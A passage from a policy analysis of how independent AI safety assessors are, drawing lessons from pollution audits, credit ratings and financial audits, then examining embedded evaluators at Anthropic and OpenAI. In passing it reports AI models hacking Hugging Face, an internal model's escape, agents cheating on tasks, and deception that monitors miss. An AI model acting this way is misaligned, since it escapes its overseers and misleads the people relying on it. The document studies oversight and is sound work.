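- Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

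Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates in the air, but the re-checks found 59% of plants above it. The auditor's figure was just below the limit in 73% of cases, compared with 19% of the re-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in 29% of readings.

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since suspiciously many readings still fell just below the particulate limit. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so more honest firms signing up for the trial can't explain the improvement.

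The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives as a 28% cut in emissions. The size of this effect is less certain than the change in reporting, because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Nearly all the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits, so an honest report was less risky for the others.

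The trial can't show how much of this was due to payment, because the researchers simultaneously changed who chose the auditor, who paid, how much, and whether anyone checked the auditor's work. They didn't have enough plants to test each change separately, and they argue that some would have done little alone. Without re-checks, an auditor could take a higher fee and carry on as before. If plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor known for leniency would still win business.

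There are two clues about the separate effects, though neither comes from random assignment. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors became more accurate at plants under the old rules if the colleges had recently re-checked their work. Those plants still chose and paid their auditors, so the prospect of a re-check may improve reports even when the client pays.

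Gujarat's regulator approved a version of the new system in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the trial. Software now assigns auditors at random, so plants can no longer choose their auditor or negotiate the price, but they still pay a fixed cost for the audit, according to J-PAL. If this works as well as the trial did, the power to choose and dismiss the auditor probably matters more than where the money comes from. The trial can't settle that question because its auditors were paid from the pool.

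### When rating agencies began to charge issuers

Credit ratings come closer to isolating the effect of payment, because two agencies changed who paid them at different times. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, while S&P kept charging investors until July 1974. For about four years, the two rated the same bonds under different payment systems.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave the same bond a higher rating than S&P did. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, worth about $51,000 a year in lower interest at 1974 prices. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees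 or had more to gain from a better rating, as one would expect if the fees caused the rise.

But a higher rating isn't necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) looks at the same change and finds that issuer-paid ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to investor-paid ratings. Where an issuer-paid agency was more optimistic, the company tended to be more profitable later. The proposed explanation is that a contract gives the agency more of the issuer's private information.

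Both explanations fit the finding that ratings rose most where issuers had most at stake, since those issuers also had the most reason to share their financial records. Charging issuers raised the ratings of ordinary corporate bonds, but it isn't clear that it made those ratings less reliable. An AI assessor could face the same trade-off, because a contract with a lab may create a conflict of interest but also give the assessor access to records that an outsider would never see.

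### Rating inflation before 2008

The evidence of harm is much stronger for collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which were central to the 2008 financial crisis. A CDO pools loans or bonds and sells claims on the pool in layers. Investors in the top layer get paid first, and issuers wanted as much of the pool as possible to be rated AAA, the highest rating.

*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) examines 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, using data from one of the three big agencies. The agency used a computer model to calculate how much of each pool deserved a AAA rating, but its staff could depart from the result. They made the AAA layer larger in 84% of cases, and the average adjustment added 12.1 percentage points. The adjustments were largest for the CDOs with the smallest AAA layers under the model. In the bottom fifth, the AAA share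 of the pool was 42.6% under the model and 69.4% in the agency's ratings.

The agencies later downgraded CDOs more severely the larger the original adjustment had been. Departing from a model can be good judgement if the analysts know something that the model leaves out, but then the adjusted deals should have turned out no worse than the others.

This doesn't prove that fees were the cause, because issuers paid for all these ratings. Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured debt ratings*, provide better evidence. After accounting for credit risk, they found that agencies gave better ratings to issuers that brought them more business. This advantage was larger for very complex deals and during the credit boom, when there was more business to win.

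Competition between agencies seems to have made the problem worse. An issuer's bank that disliked a preliminary CDO rating could pay a small fee to break the contract, then try another agency. According to *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, agencies raised their ratings above their models' results when a competitor used more lenient assumptions. By October 2008, Citigroup, AIG and Merrill Lynch alone had written down about $93 billion on one type of CDO, according to *Credit Rating Crisis* (2010).

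Credit rating agencies continued to favor the companies that pay them after the financial crisis. In *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, Herpfer and Maturana (2025) studied companies whose loans become more expensive if their rating falls. Agencies were slower to downgrade these companies when a downgrade would raise their borrowing costs, especially if they were among the agencies' most profitable clients. This continued even after legal settlements with the US government.

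Charging someone else can also create new conflicts. An investor who already owns a bond would like its rating to stay high. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment in which participants who rated companies for a paying investor leaned towards the result that suited the investor's position, though less so when the company had more sophisticated investors. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* argues that regulators' reliance on ratings probably distorted them more than who paid for them did. If the rules let a bank hold less capital against AAA bonds, a bank that buys them may want an inflated rating as much as the seller does. Something similar could happen in AI if companies needed a certificate to satisfy an insurer or a regulator and didn't much care whether it was accurate.

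### Auditors after Enron

Financial audits provide the best evidence that being paid by the client can be fairly harmless. The modern US rules date from the collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001. In 2000, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and another $27 million for other services. An auditor in that position could lose the consulting work by being strict about the accounts.

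Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which severely restricted the other services that auditors could sell to their audit clients. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* judges that this part of the system seems to be working. The act also put auditors under an oversight board with the power to investigate and fine them, but companies went on paying the firms that audit them. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US securities regulator also wanted to make companies change auditors regularly, but that Congress did not adopt the idea.

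Researchers often test whether fees affect auditors by looking at going-concern opinions, which warn that a company may not survive the next year. Clients dislike these warnings because they can frighten lenders, so an auditor trying to protect its fees might avoid giving one. *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no significant link between the warnings and audit fees, fees for other services, or total fees. It concluded that the risk of lawsuits and a damaged reputation outweighed the gain from pleasing a client. *Auditor Fees and Going-Concern Reporting Decisions on Bankrupt Companies* also found no significant link among 203 companies that went bankrupt between 2002 and 2013, after the new law.

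Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange, however, found that Australian auditors gave fewer going-concern warnings to struggling clients that paid them more for other services. Those auditors may have been protecting their income, but they may also have known the clients better and so given fewer false alarms.

These results are good evidence that a larger fee doesn't automatically lead to a milder opinion. They are much weaker evidence that client payment does no harm, because the client paid in every case. If all auditors were slightly too lenient, whatever their fee, comparing large fees with small ones would not reveal it. The Gujarat researchers could detect general leniency because they had independent measurements and a second system to compare with the first.

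The renewal calculation also helps explain why large audit firms might resist pressure. For a firm with 1,000 equal clients, the $4 million loss from a harsh report is less than 0.05% of expected fees. Enron was worth far more to Arthur Andersen than the average client, but Andersen lost much more by failing than it could have earned from Enron.

### What applies to AI

Assessing frontier AI models is more like rating CDOs than auditing accounts. It shares the conditions under which rating agencies did worst: complicated new products, a few large clients who matter a great deal, and heavy reliance on judgement.

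An assessor with five equal lab clients would lose 8.9% of its expected fees by offending one of them, if the other four did not react. In such a small industry, the other four would probably hear about it, and there are few other labs to replace them as clients. But assessors are scarce too, so a lab that dropped a respected one after a bad report might have trouble finding another that outsiders trusted. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that organisations dedicated to evaluating frontier AI safety had only a few hundred full-time staff between them. Duflo and colleagues also think that auditors have better incentives in concentrated markets, but they add that recent American history shows this is not enough without regulators.

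Access matters more for AI assessors than it did for auditors in Gujarat. A plant there that failed to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, though around three in ten plants still submitted nothing in a given year. Labs generally choose whether to let an assessor in, so the renewal calculation also applies to an assessor that charges nothing, if each year's access replaces the fee. A harsh report would reduce the expected number of future years with access from nine to five. Paying AI assessors from a central pool would not remove this pressure if labs could still refuse them entry.

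Gujarat's auditors also had a clear standard, a particulate limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, so an auditor who wanted to pass a dirty plant generally had to make up a number. AI has no settled limit on how often an agent may deceive its user, and Brundage and colleagues say that labs' claims about their safeguards are often too vague to verify. An assessor can therefore please a client without writing anything false. If an agent cheats on 1% of tasks, an assessor that tests it on 500 tasks will almost certainly catch it at least once, but one that tests it on 50 has about a 60% chance of finding no cheating, which it could truthfully report.

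The re-checks would also be hard to copy for AI models. The engineering colleges could measure the same pollutants in the same place a few days later, without depending on the auditor's word. But a lab can change a model, or the software around it, within a few days, and anyone repeating a test on an unreleased model needs the lab's permission. Errors are also harder to discover later than in finance, where researchers can eventually see which opinions were wrong because bonds default and companies go bankrupt. A report that wrongly clears a model of deception may go uncorrected for years, because the deception is hidden.

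Carbon offsets have a similar problem. A company buys an offset to pay for a cut in emissions elsewhere, and an auditor must judge what emissions would have been without the project, which nobody can observe. Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) describes a study by Cary Coglianese and Cynthia Giles of 95 projects that earlier research had found to exaggerate their benefits. At least one of these projects had been passed by 64% of the still-active auditors approved by Verra, the largest registry of voluntary offsets. Giles called this evidence of a "structural problem", according to Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025).

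Verra objected in *Beyond the Headlines* that the researchers had deliberately picked bad projects from a total of 2,485. This is a fair criticism of any attempt to estimate how often audits fail. If the 95 projects had been spread randomly among auditors who each handled 30 projects, about 69% of auditors would have passed at least one of them. The finding still makes it harder to blame a few rogue firms. But it can't show that payment was the cause, because there was no comparison group of auditors chosen and paid by someone other than those they inspected.

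AI assessors may behave better than Gujarat's auditors did, because many work for nonprofits and took the job out of worry about AI, whereas some of the auditors were selling reports for less than it cost to take the readings. But the Gujarat firms that worked under both sets of rules were more honest under the new ones, so their honesty depended partly on the rules and not only on character. A sense of mission can also add to the pressure, because an evaluator who believes their work inside a lab is preventing a disaster has a strong reason to keep their access, and might tone down a report to do so.

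## How independent are the outside assessors working inside the labs?

In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei promised to give a team of outside assessors "ongoing, employee-like access" to the company. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman made a similar promise on September 12. Under the agreements that followed, the assessors can reach their own conclusions, but the labs control what the assessors see, how much evidence they can publish and whether they can come back.

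### An earlier warning

Epoch AI, the research group that estimates the labs' computing power, was criticised for a much simpler arrangement. In November 2024 it released FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard maths problems for testing AI models. Existing models solved fewer than 2% of them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25%.

The same day, Epoch AI acknowledged in a revised paper that OpenAI had supported the work, and in January 2025 it gave a fuller account. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to many of the problems and solutions, but had verbally agreed not to train on them. Epoch AI's contract barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, so some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. Epoch AI admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to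 tell them.

There is no good evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems or that Epoch AI favoured the company. In April 2025, Epoch AI published a score of about 10% for the released version of o3, well below OpenAI's figure, though OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power. The secrecy caused the damage, because readers can't take a tie into account if they don't know about it. Apollo Research and Transluce avoided this mistake in 2026 by publishing the main conditions of their work at OpenAI at the start.

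### METR inside Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic brought six employees of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, into its offices and gave them company equipment. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), their access to internal tools is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

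METR has long said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. There is no known fee for its work at Anthropic.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions within categories of sensitive information that the agreement defines in advance, but it decides whether a passage belongs in one of them. That power could matter more than the list of categories, because a category can be broad. If one were information useful to competitors, for example, it could cover almost anything about how Anthropic trains its models.

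The best evidence of how Anthropic uses redaction comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR started this work in August, before the embedding, under broader redaction terms that let Anthropic remove anything not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to tell readers whether the redactions affected its findings, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

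METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 times or three times the old one. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9 times, while other assumptions, most of which fit the data about equally well, gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR based its estimate partly on evidence that the public can't see, and it wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

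Redaction can skew the public evidence even when a lab applies its rules honestly. Suppose an assessor finds one technique that triples the speed of an experiment and another that makes no difference. The first finding is far more useful to a rival, so the lab removes it and leaves the second. The lab then looks slower to readers than it is, and only the assessor's overall conclusion can correct that impression.

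Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to check. He defended them by saying that the missing material had commercial value and might help competitors speed up their research. This argument is serious on safety as well as commercial grounds, since a report that helped every lab speed up could do more harm than good. How much a lab will hide also seems to depend on what is being assessed. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four labs shared internal models and private information, then approved what METR could disclose. Except where the report noted otherwise, no redaction mattered to its conclusions.

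There is some evidence that METR will contradict Anthropic. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. A private version of the report was less definite, with a central estimate just under two. METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic let METR publish this, but it was a fairly easy test of independence because the finding helped Amodei's argument. He had already called for slower development, naming AI's role in building its successors as his first concern. A finding that Anthropic had broken one of its own safety rules would be a harder test.

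In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) says flatly that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that METR might have to recuse itself if held to the standard for accountants, who would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people and points out that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

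The complaint about social ties is a good reason to want other assessors as well, but excluding everyone with such ties would rule out many of the people who understand these models best. METR also disclosed the ties itself, so readers can discount its findings. The complaint about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares the arrangement with the resident examiners who work inside banks. In the US, the regulator that examines national banks gets most of its money from fees those banks pay, so its examiners also depend on the industry's money. But a bank cannot remove its examiners, and the regulator can order it to change its practices, whereas METR can only publish its findings.

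### The pilots at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its first embedded assessors on November 16. Apollo Research, METR and Transluce will assess OpenAI's models and safeguards, while the fourth, Goodfire, mainly supplies analysis to OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo's team of six will spend four months studying whether models covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. In a July 2026 assessment listed in Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, Apollo tested GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception and sabotage and compared it with pre-release versions and other recent OpenAI models. The team will now have access to selected unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data and records of behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged.

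METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI chose the run or agreed to it, but METR sets its own priorities within it, according to a description by OpenAI that Mowshowitz quotes. The two organisations have also agreed in outline on an assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

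Transluce has the shortest stay, six weeks from early December. It will review OpenAI's alignment tests to see how well they capture problems such as deception and reward hacking. Transluce gets access to a handful of models, including their unedited written reasoning, and to many transcripts from earlier training and test runs. It can request more access during the review, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions.

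Transluce and its staff take no payment for this work. OpenAI pays for compute and supplies devices and a temporary workspace. This saves Transluce money but isn't income, since the compute is useful only for the assessment. METR's policy against fees would presumably apply at OpenAI too. It isn't clear whether OpenAI pays Apollo.

### Who may talk, publish and appeal

Transluce staff need OpenAI's approval to work on site, and OpenAI can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. A lab needs some check like this before it shows outsiders an unreleased model. But it could also use this power to keep out a well-informed critic, especially if it interprets "conflict of interest" broadly.

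OpenAI's protocols for all its embedded assessors also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period makes people wait before they move between an assessor and a lab. A researcher who would have to wait six months may still want the job, but the wait makes the offer less attractive and leaves more time for an overly favorable report to be exposed, which would embarrass the researcher.

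Rules about conversations with employees affect what Apollo can learn and publish. OpenAI approves a list of employees the assessors can talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, NPR reports. Apollo can publish something an employee mentioned only after OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently.

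Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. If Apollo had access to the monitoring records, it could look for the gap and publish what it found. Without access, it would need OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could tell readers so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions. An attestation rule protects against gossip and honest mistakes, but it also alerts the company to what its staff have said.

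OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce can test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it agreed not to publish any results on such models, which is a more serious limit. If OpenAI's tests missed 5% of deceptive behaviour in a released model and 40% in an internal one, the public would learn only the first figure. This is a large gap, because an internal research model was responsible for the escape that made OpenAI pause training in September. The full findings still go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

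Labs can influence when a report appears as well as what it contains. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's September principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. Security researchers commonly give companies time to repair a flaw that criminals could exploit. The argument for delay is weaker when assessors find that a model deceives its users and the company is still selling the model.

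If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can appeal to executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or go directly to the committee. This is better than letting the staff who requested a redaction make the final decision. But according to the campaign page *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The other two are Zico Kolter of Gray Swan, who became the committee's chair in 2024, and Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026 and founded the research centre where METR began. Christiano might be unusually willing to listen to assessors, but his link to METR is also another personal tie between an assessor and a lab.

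| | METR at Anthropic | METR at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | One assessment agreed, another in outline | Four months | Six weeks; both sides intend a follow-up |
| Who pays | METR's policy is to take no fee; Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace | METR's policy is to take no fee | Unclear whether there is a fee; OpenAI supplies tools and compute | No fee; OpenAI supplies compute, devices and workspace |
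| Who sets the scope | METR, within the access Anthropic gives | Both agree on the training run; METR sets priorities within it | Four questions agreed with OpenAI | Both agree on the subject; OpenAI rules on requests for more access |
| What the assessor can see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams can see | Models, transcripts and monitoring records from one run | Selected models, training records and approved staff | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
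| What it can publish | Findings, minus redactions in agreed categories | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information | Two reports, with limits on evidence from conversations | One report, on released models only |
| Who settles disputes | Anthropic decides what falls within the categories | Presumably as for Transluce | Presumably as for Transluce | OpenAI's executives, then the foundation's safety committee |

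### Is this employee-like access?

Transluce writes that its access in its own pilot is "not comparable" to an employee's. Other researchers criticised the programme as a whole. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees. Von Arx said these conversations help outsiders find their blind spots. None of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

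OpenAI replied that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance in assessing safety claims.

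The critics are right about Altman's promise. An employee doesn't usually need permission to talk to a colleague, and the lack of an industry standard doesn't change the meaning of "employee-like". Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies, without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge. He still welcomed the pilots because OpenAI had picked credible assessors without being forced to.

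Apollo Research accepted less access than it had recently called necessary. On September 29, its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that outside testers need the same access as employees to test meaningfully. Apollo said tests of the finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the controls around a model, which an outsider with access only to the model can't examine. Seven weeks later, Apollo announced a pilot with "scoped rules of access".

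This was probably a reasonable compromise, since refusing would have left Apollo with less access. The pilot will let Apollo study training and internal use, which addresses much of its complaint about testing only finished models. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on a lab's decisions. None of the known terms requires OpenAI to act on a finding.

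GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from an AI policy research group, offers a more specific standard by recommending continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear way to escalate concerns. METR's ongoing placement at Anthropic comes closest to continuous assessment. Apollo's two reports would be frequent enough for its four-month stay at OpenAI, but a model that OpenAI begins training after Apollo leaves would get no such scrutiny unless OpenAI extended the arrangement. Transluce's pilot has the clearest known route for complaints, but it lasts only six weeks.

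### The dismissals at OpenAI

By early October, OpenAI had dismissed three employees who worked on safety, in a dispute centred on an accusation that researchers had shared information with METR. NPR reports that the three later said they worried that OpenAI was backing away from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack.

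Passing information to evaluators was therefore part of Korbak's job, and the disagreement is about what the researchers had permission to share. Outsiders can't judge that without knowing what the information was. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in enforcing its limits. If any employee could decide alone what to give an assessor, a lab would probably be much more reluctant to let assessors in. But METR is one of the organisations that OpenAI has since invited to look for failures its own staff may have missed, and METR can hardly do that without help from those staff.

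When the November pilots were announced, Korbak wrote that embedded auditing would work only if auditors really got employee-level access, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to quietly drop. Korbak has reason to resent the company, but the published terms support his criticism about access.

The dismissals could make other employees more cautious, whatever the reason for them. An engineer who knows about a hidden problem and isn't on the approved list can't raise it with Apollo in confidence, because Apollo must involve OpenAI. The engineer also knows that colleagues lost their jobs after a dispute over talking to an assessor. Saying nothing is safer, even if OpenAI would have welcomed the information.

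Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concluded that for now the labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, saw the dismissals as evidence against relying on companies to regulate themselves. Koch helps AI whistleblowers speak out, so he is not neutral, but his argument doesn't depend on why OpenAI dismissed these three. A system that depends on employees to reveal problems works badly if the employer can punish them and outsiders can't tell whether the punishment was fair.

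### What an unpaid assessor can lose

As the renewal calculation showed, an assessor that takes no fee can still lose access. Transluce may soon face that risk. Its pilot should end around mid-January, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it in early 2027 with a more complete assessment and broader access. They have not settled the details, so Transluce may be negotiating the second project while it writes its report on the pilot. If, for example, the second project would last 26 weeks and a harsh report cut the chance of it from 90% to 60%, Transluce would lose almost eight weeks of expected access, which is longer than the whole pilot.

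Access can also bring in money indirectly. A donor who wants to support good evaluations will probably prefer an organisation with access to the labs, so an evaluator that loses access may find fundraising harder. Staff who joined to work with unreleased models may also leave. These risks can put pressure on an assessor even without a threat from the lab, if the assessor suspects that a friendlier report would make the next negotiation easier.

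The labs are under some pressure too. Amodei named METR when he made his commitment, so dropping it after a critical report would embarrass Anthropic. METR also works at both labs, and if one shut it out, it could continue at the other and explain publicly what had happened. Transluce's right to report refused requests discourages OpenAI from refusing without a good reason. These protections are stronger for a famous assessor than for a new one. The White House Accord protects assessors less than it might, because the companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators in general, so a lab could replace its harshest assessor with a milder one and still keep the pledge.

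### Apollo's other business

Apollo sells Watcher, software for monitoring AI agents, which gives it a tie to this market that METR does not appear to have. Part of Apollo's job at OpenAI is to assess whether the company would detect a model's reasoning about subverting its controls. Apollo will see OpenAI's own monitoring systems and will be judging the same kind of work it sells.

Apollo's commercial interest could bias a report in either direction. A finding that even OpenAI misses a lot of misbehaviour would help advertise monitoring software such as Apollo's Watcher. If Apollo hoped to sell Watcher to OpenAI, a milder report might be better for business, though there is no public sign that OpenAI is a customer. Apollo's staff could also learn things about OpenAI's monitors that would help them improve Watcher, and even under a strict confidentiality agreement, they would find it hard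 not to use what they had learned.

Watcher could nevertheless make Apollo more independent over time. In December 2024, Apollo was still seeking recurring seven-figure commitments from philanthropists, and its leaders were spending a lot of their time on fundraising (Apollo Research, 2024). Selling Watcher to hundreds of ordinary companies would give Apollo income that no lab or single donor could withdraw. But monitoring software works best when it can read an agent's full reasoning, and a lab could make Watcher less useful by showing customers less of that reasoning, even if no lab ever bought it.

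## Which rules would make paid providers more independent?

Most proposed rules deal with money, which a provider can refuse on its own, but rules about access and publication need the labs' consent or a law.

### Limits that providers set for themselves

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety and tests models, limits funding from for-profit AI developers and charities acting on their behalf to a combined 10% of its annual revenue. This is stricter than the 10% to 15% benchmark in other professions, which applies to each client separately.

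The cap only works for an organisation with plenty of other money. For every dollar FAR.AI takes from developers, it needs nine from elsewhere. With annual revenue of $10 million, it could earn $1 million from labs, which is roughly what Brundage and colleagues estimate one fairly thorough audit would cost. If every assessor adopted the cap, donors, governments and other customers would have to supply $9 for each $1 from the labs, and some of the donors got their money from lab shares.

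FAR.AI charges developers market rates where practical because it doesn't want to subsidise private companies. Its reason is a fair criticism of assessors that refuse payment. When METR assesses Anthropic without a fee, METR's donors pay for work that benefits a company worth $1.5 trillion.

FAR.AI also keeps the right to publish insights that don't reveal confidential information, and it has turned down contracts that restricted this right. It may delay publishing a finding until a company has fixed a dangerous flaw, but not to protect the company from competitors. Still, it signs nondisclosure agreements and often can't comment on its tests of unreleased models. The cap makes FAR.AI less dependent on companies' money, but they can still restrict what it publishes about the models outsiders know least about.

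A complete ban on company money is simpler to check. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, takes no funding from for-profit organisations. The wording of this rule would still allow a grant from the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation or a large gift from an Anthropic employee. IAPS could turn these down because it also refuses money that it believes might compromise its independence. Outsiders have to trust its judgement about which money that is.

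Transluce's policy relies more on disclosure, which is easy and covers several ties at once. The public can see that 38% of its 2025 revenue came from the holdings of OpenAI and Anthropic employees, but disclosure doesn't reduce that share. In an appeal for donations, Transluce wrote that earned revenue made up about 20% of its funding and that it hoped to turn this into a sustainable business. It said donations would let it put the public interest first when commercial incentives conflicted with it. The policy will face a harder test if the business grows and a developer wants to become a large customer.

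None of these policies gives an assessor a right of access. In its report on four labs' internal models, METR wrote that it had tried "not to invite salient comparisons between companies" on capabilities or safety, though a buyer or regulator might want exactly that comparison. According to a reader's comment on the report, METR acknowledged in a footnote that a company could have left the exercise without the public knowing, and that METR had held back unflattering claims to preserve working relationships. METR stood by its conclusions. It takes no fees for such work, so this caution came from its dependence on the companies for access.

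### What AEF-1 asks of evaluators

AEF-1 is a voluntary standard for outside evaluations of AI systems, with a checklist for evaluators to fill in. The AI Evaluator Forum published it in December 2025. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the forum, so evaluators wrote these rules for themselves. Transluce, METR and SecureBio were early adopters.

**Control.** The company under evaluation must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. This rule limits ownership ties between the two, but Bak-Coleman points out that it doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling the evaluator. OpenAI could control an organisation that evaluates Anthropic, as long as the evaluator disclosed any shares OpenAI held. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology are stricter about the people who write their medical guidelines. A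 panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

Brundage and colleagues cite AEF-1 for the rule that an evaluator's payment must not depend on the results. AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose financial dependence but does not seem to cap it. An evaluator that earned 60% of its income from one lab could presumably comply by disclosing this, unless the dependence amounted to financial control.

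AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including shares. Its checklist asks whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. METR could truthfully answer no for its assessment of Anthropic, although one of its evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from METR's own disclosures, which went further than the checklist required. The checklist also doesn't cover people who recently left a lab. The journal PNAS asks its authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. AEF-1 could easily add a similar question, and one about job offers.

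Evaluators should be free to choose what to measure, how to draw out a model's behaviour and what counts as failure. Otherwise a lab could ask them to run only the tests it expects its model to pass.

Evaluators have to disclose who they are, what they examined, how the lab limited their access and what they could not publish. This shows readers how much evaluators depend on the lab for access and permission to publish, but does not reduce that dependence. Transluce plans to use AEF-1 to document its conditions at OpenAI, which already include a ban on publishing results about internal models.

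Disclosure under AEF-1 would help outside researchers too. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) applied the standard to 12 evaluation projects, including joint tests by several governments. The contracts were confidential, so the researchers judged access and independence from visible signs. Some projects also didn't fit the standard well, because AEF-1 is written for outsiders evaluating a developer's system.

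Bak-Coleman concludes that AEF-1 makes captured evaluations look independent. That seems too harsh for a standard presented as a set of minimum conditions, and whose disclosures supplied some of his examples. But no checklist can stop an evaluator from depending on a lab for its next project. The AI Evaluator Forum went further in its September 2026 letter, asking for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report, though it didn't specify where that funding would come from.

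### An auditing profession for frontier AI

Brundage and colleagues want to turn today's loosely defined assessments into a profession like accountancy. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can detect | Cost | Independence rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
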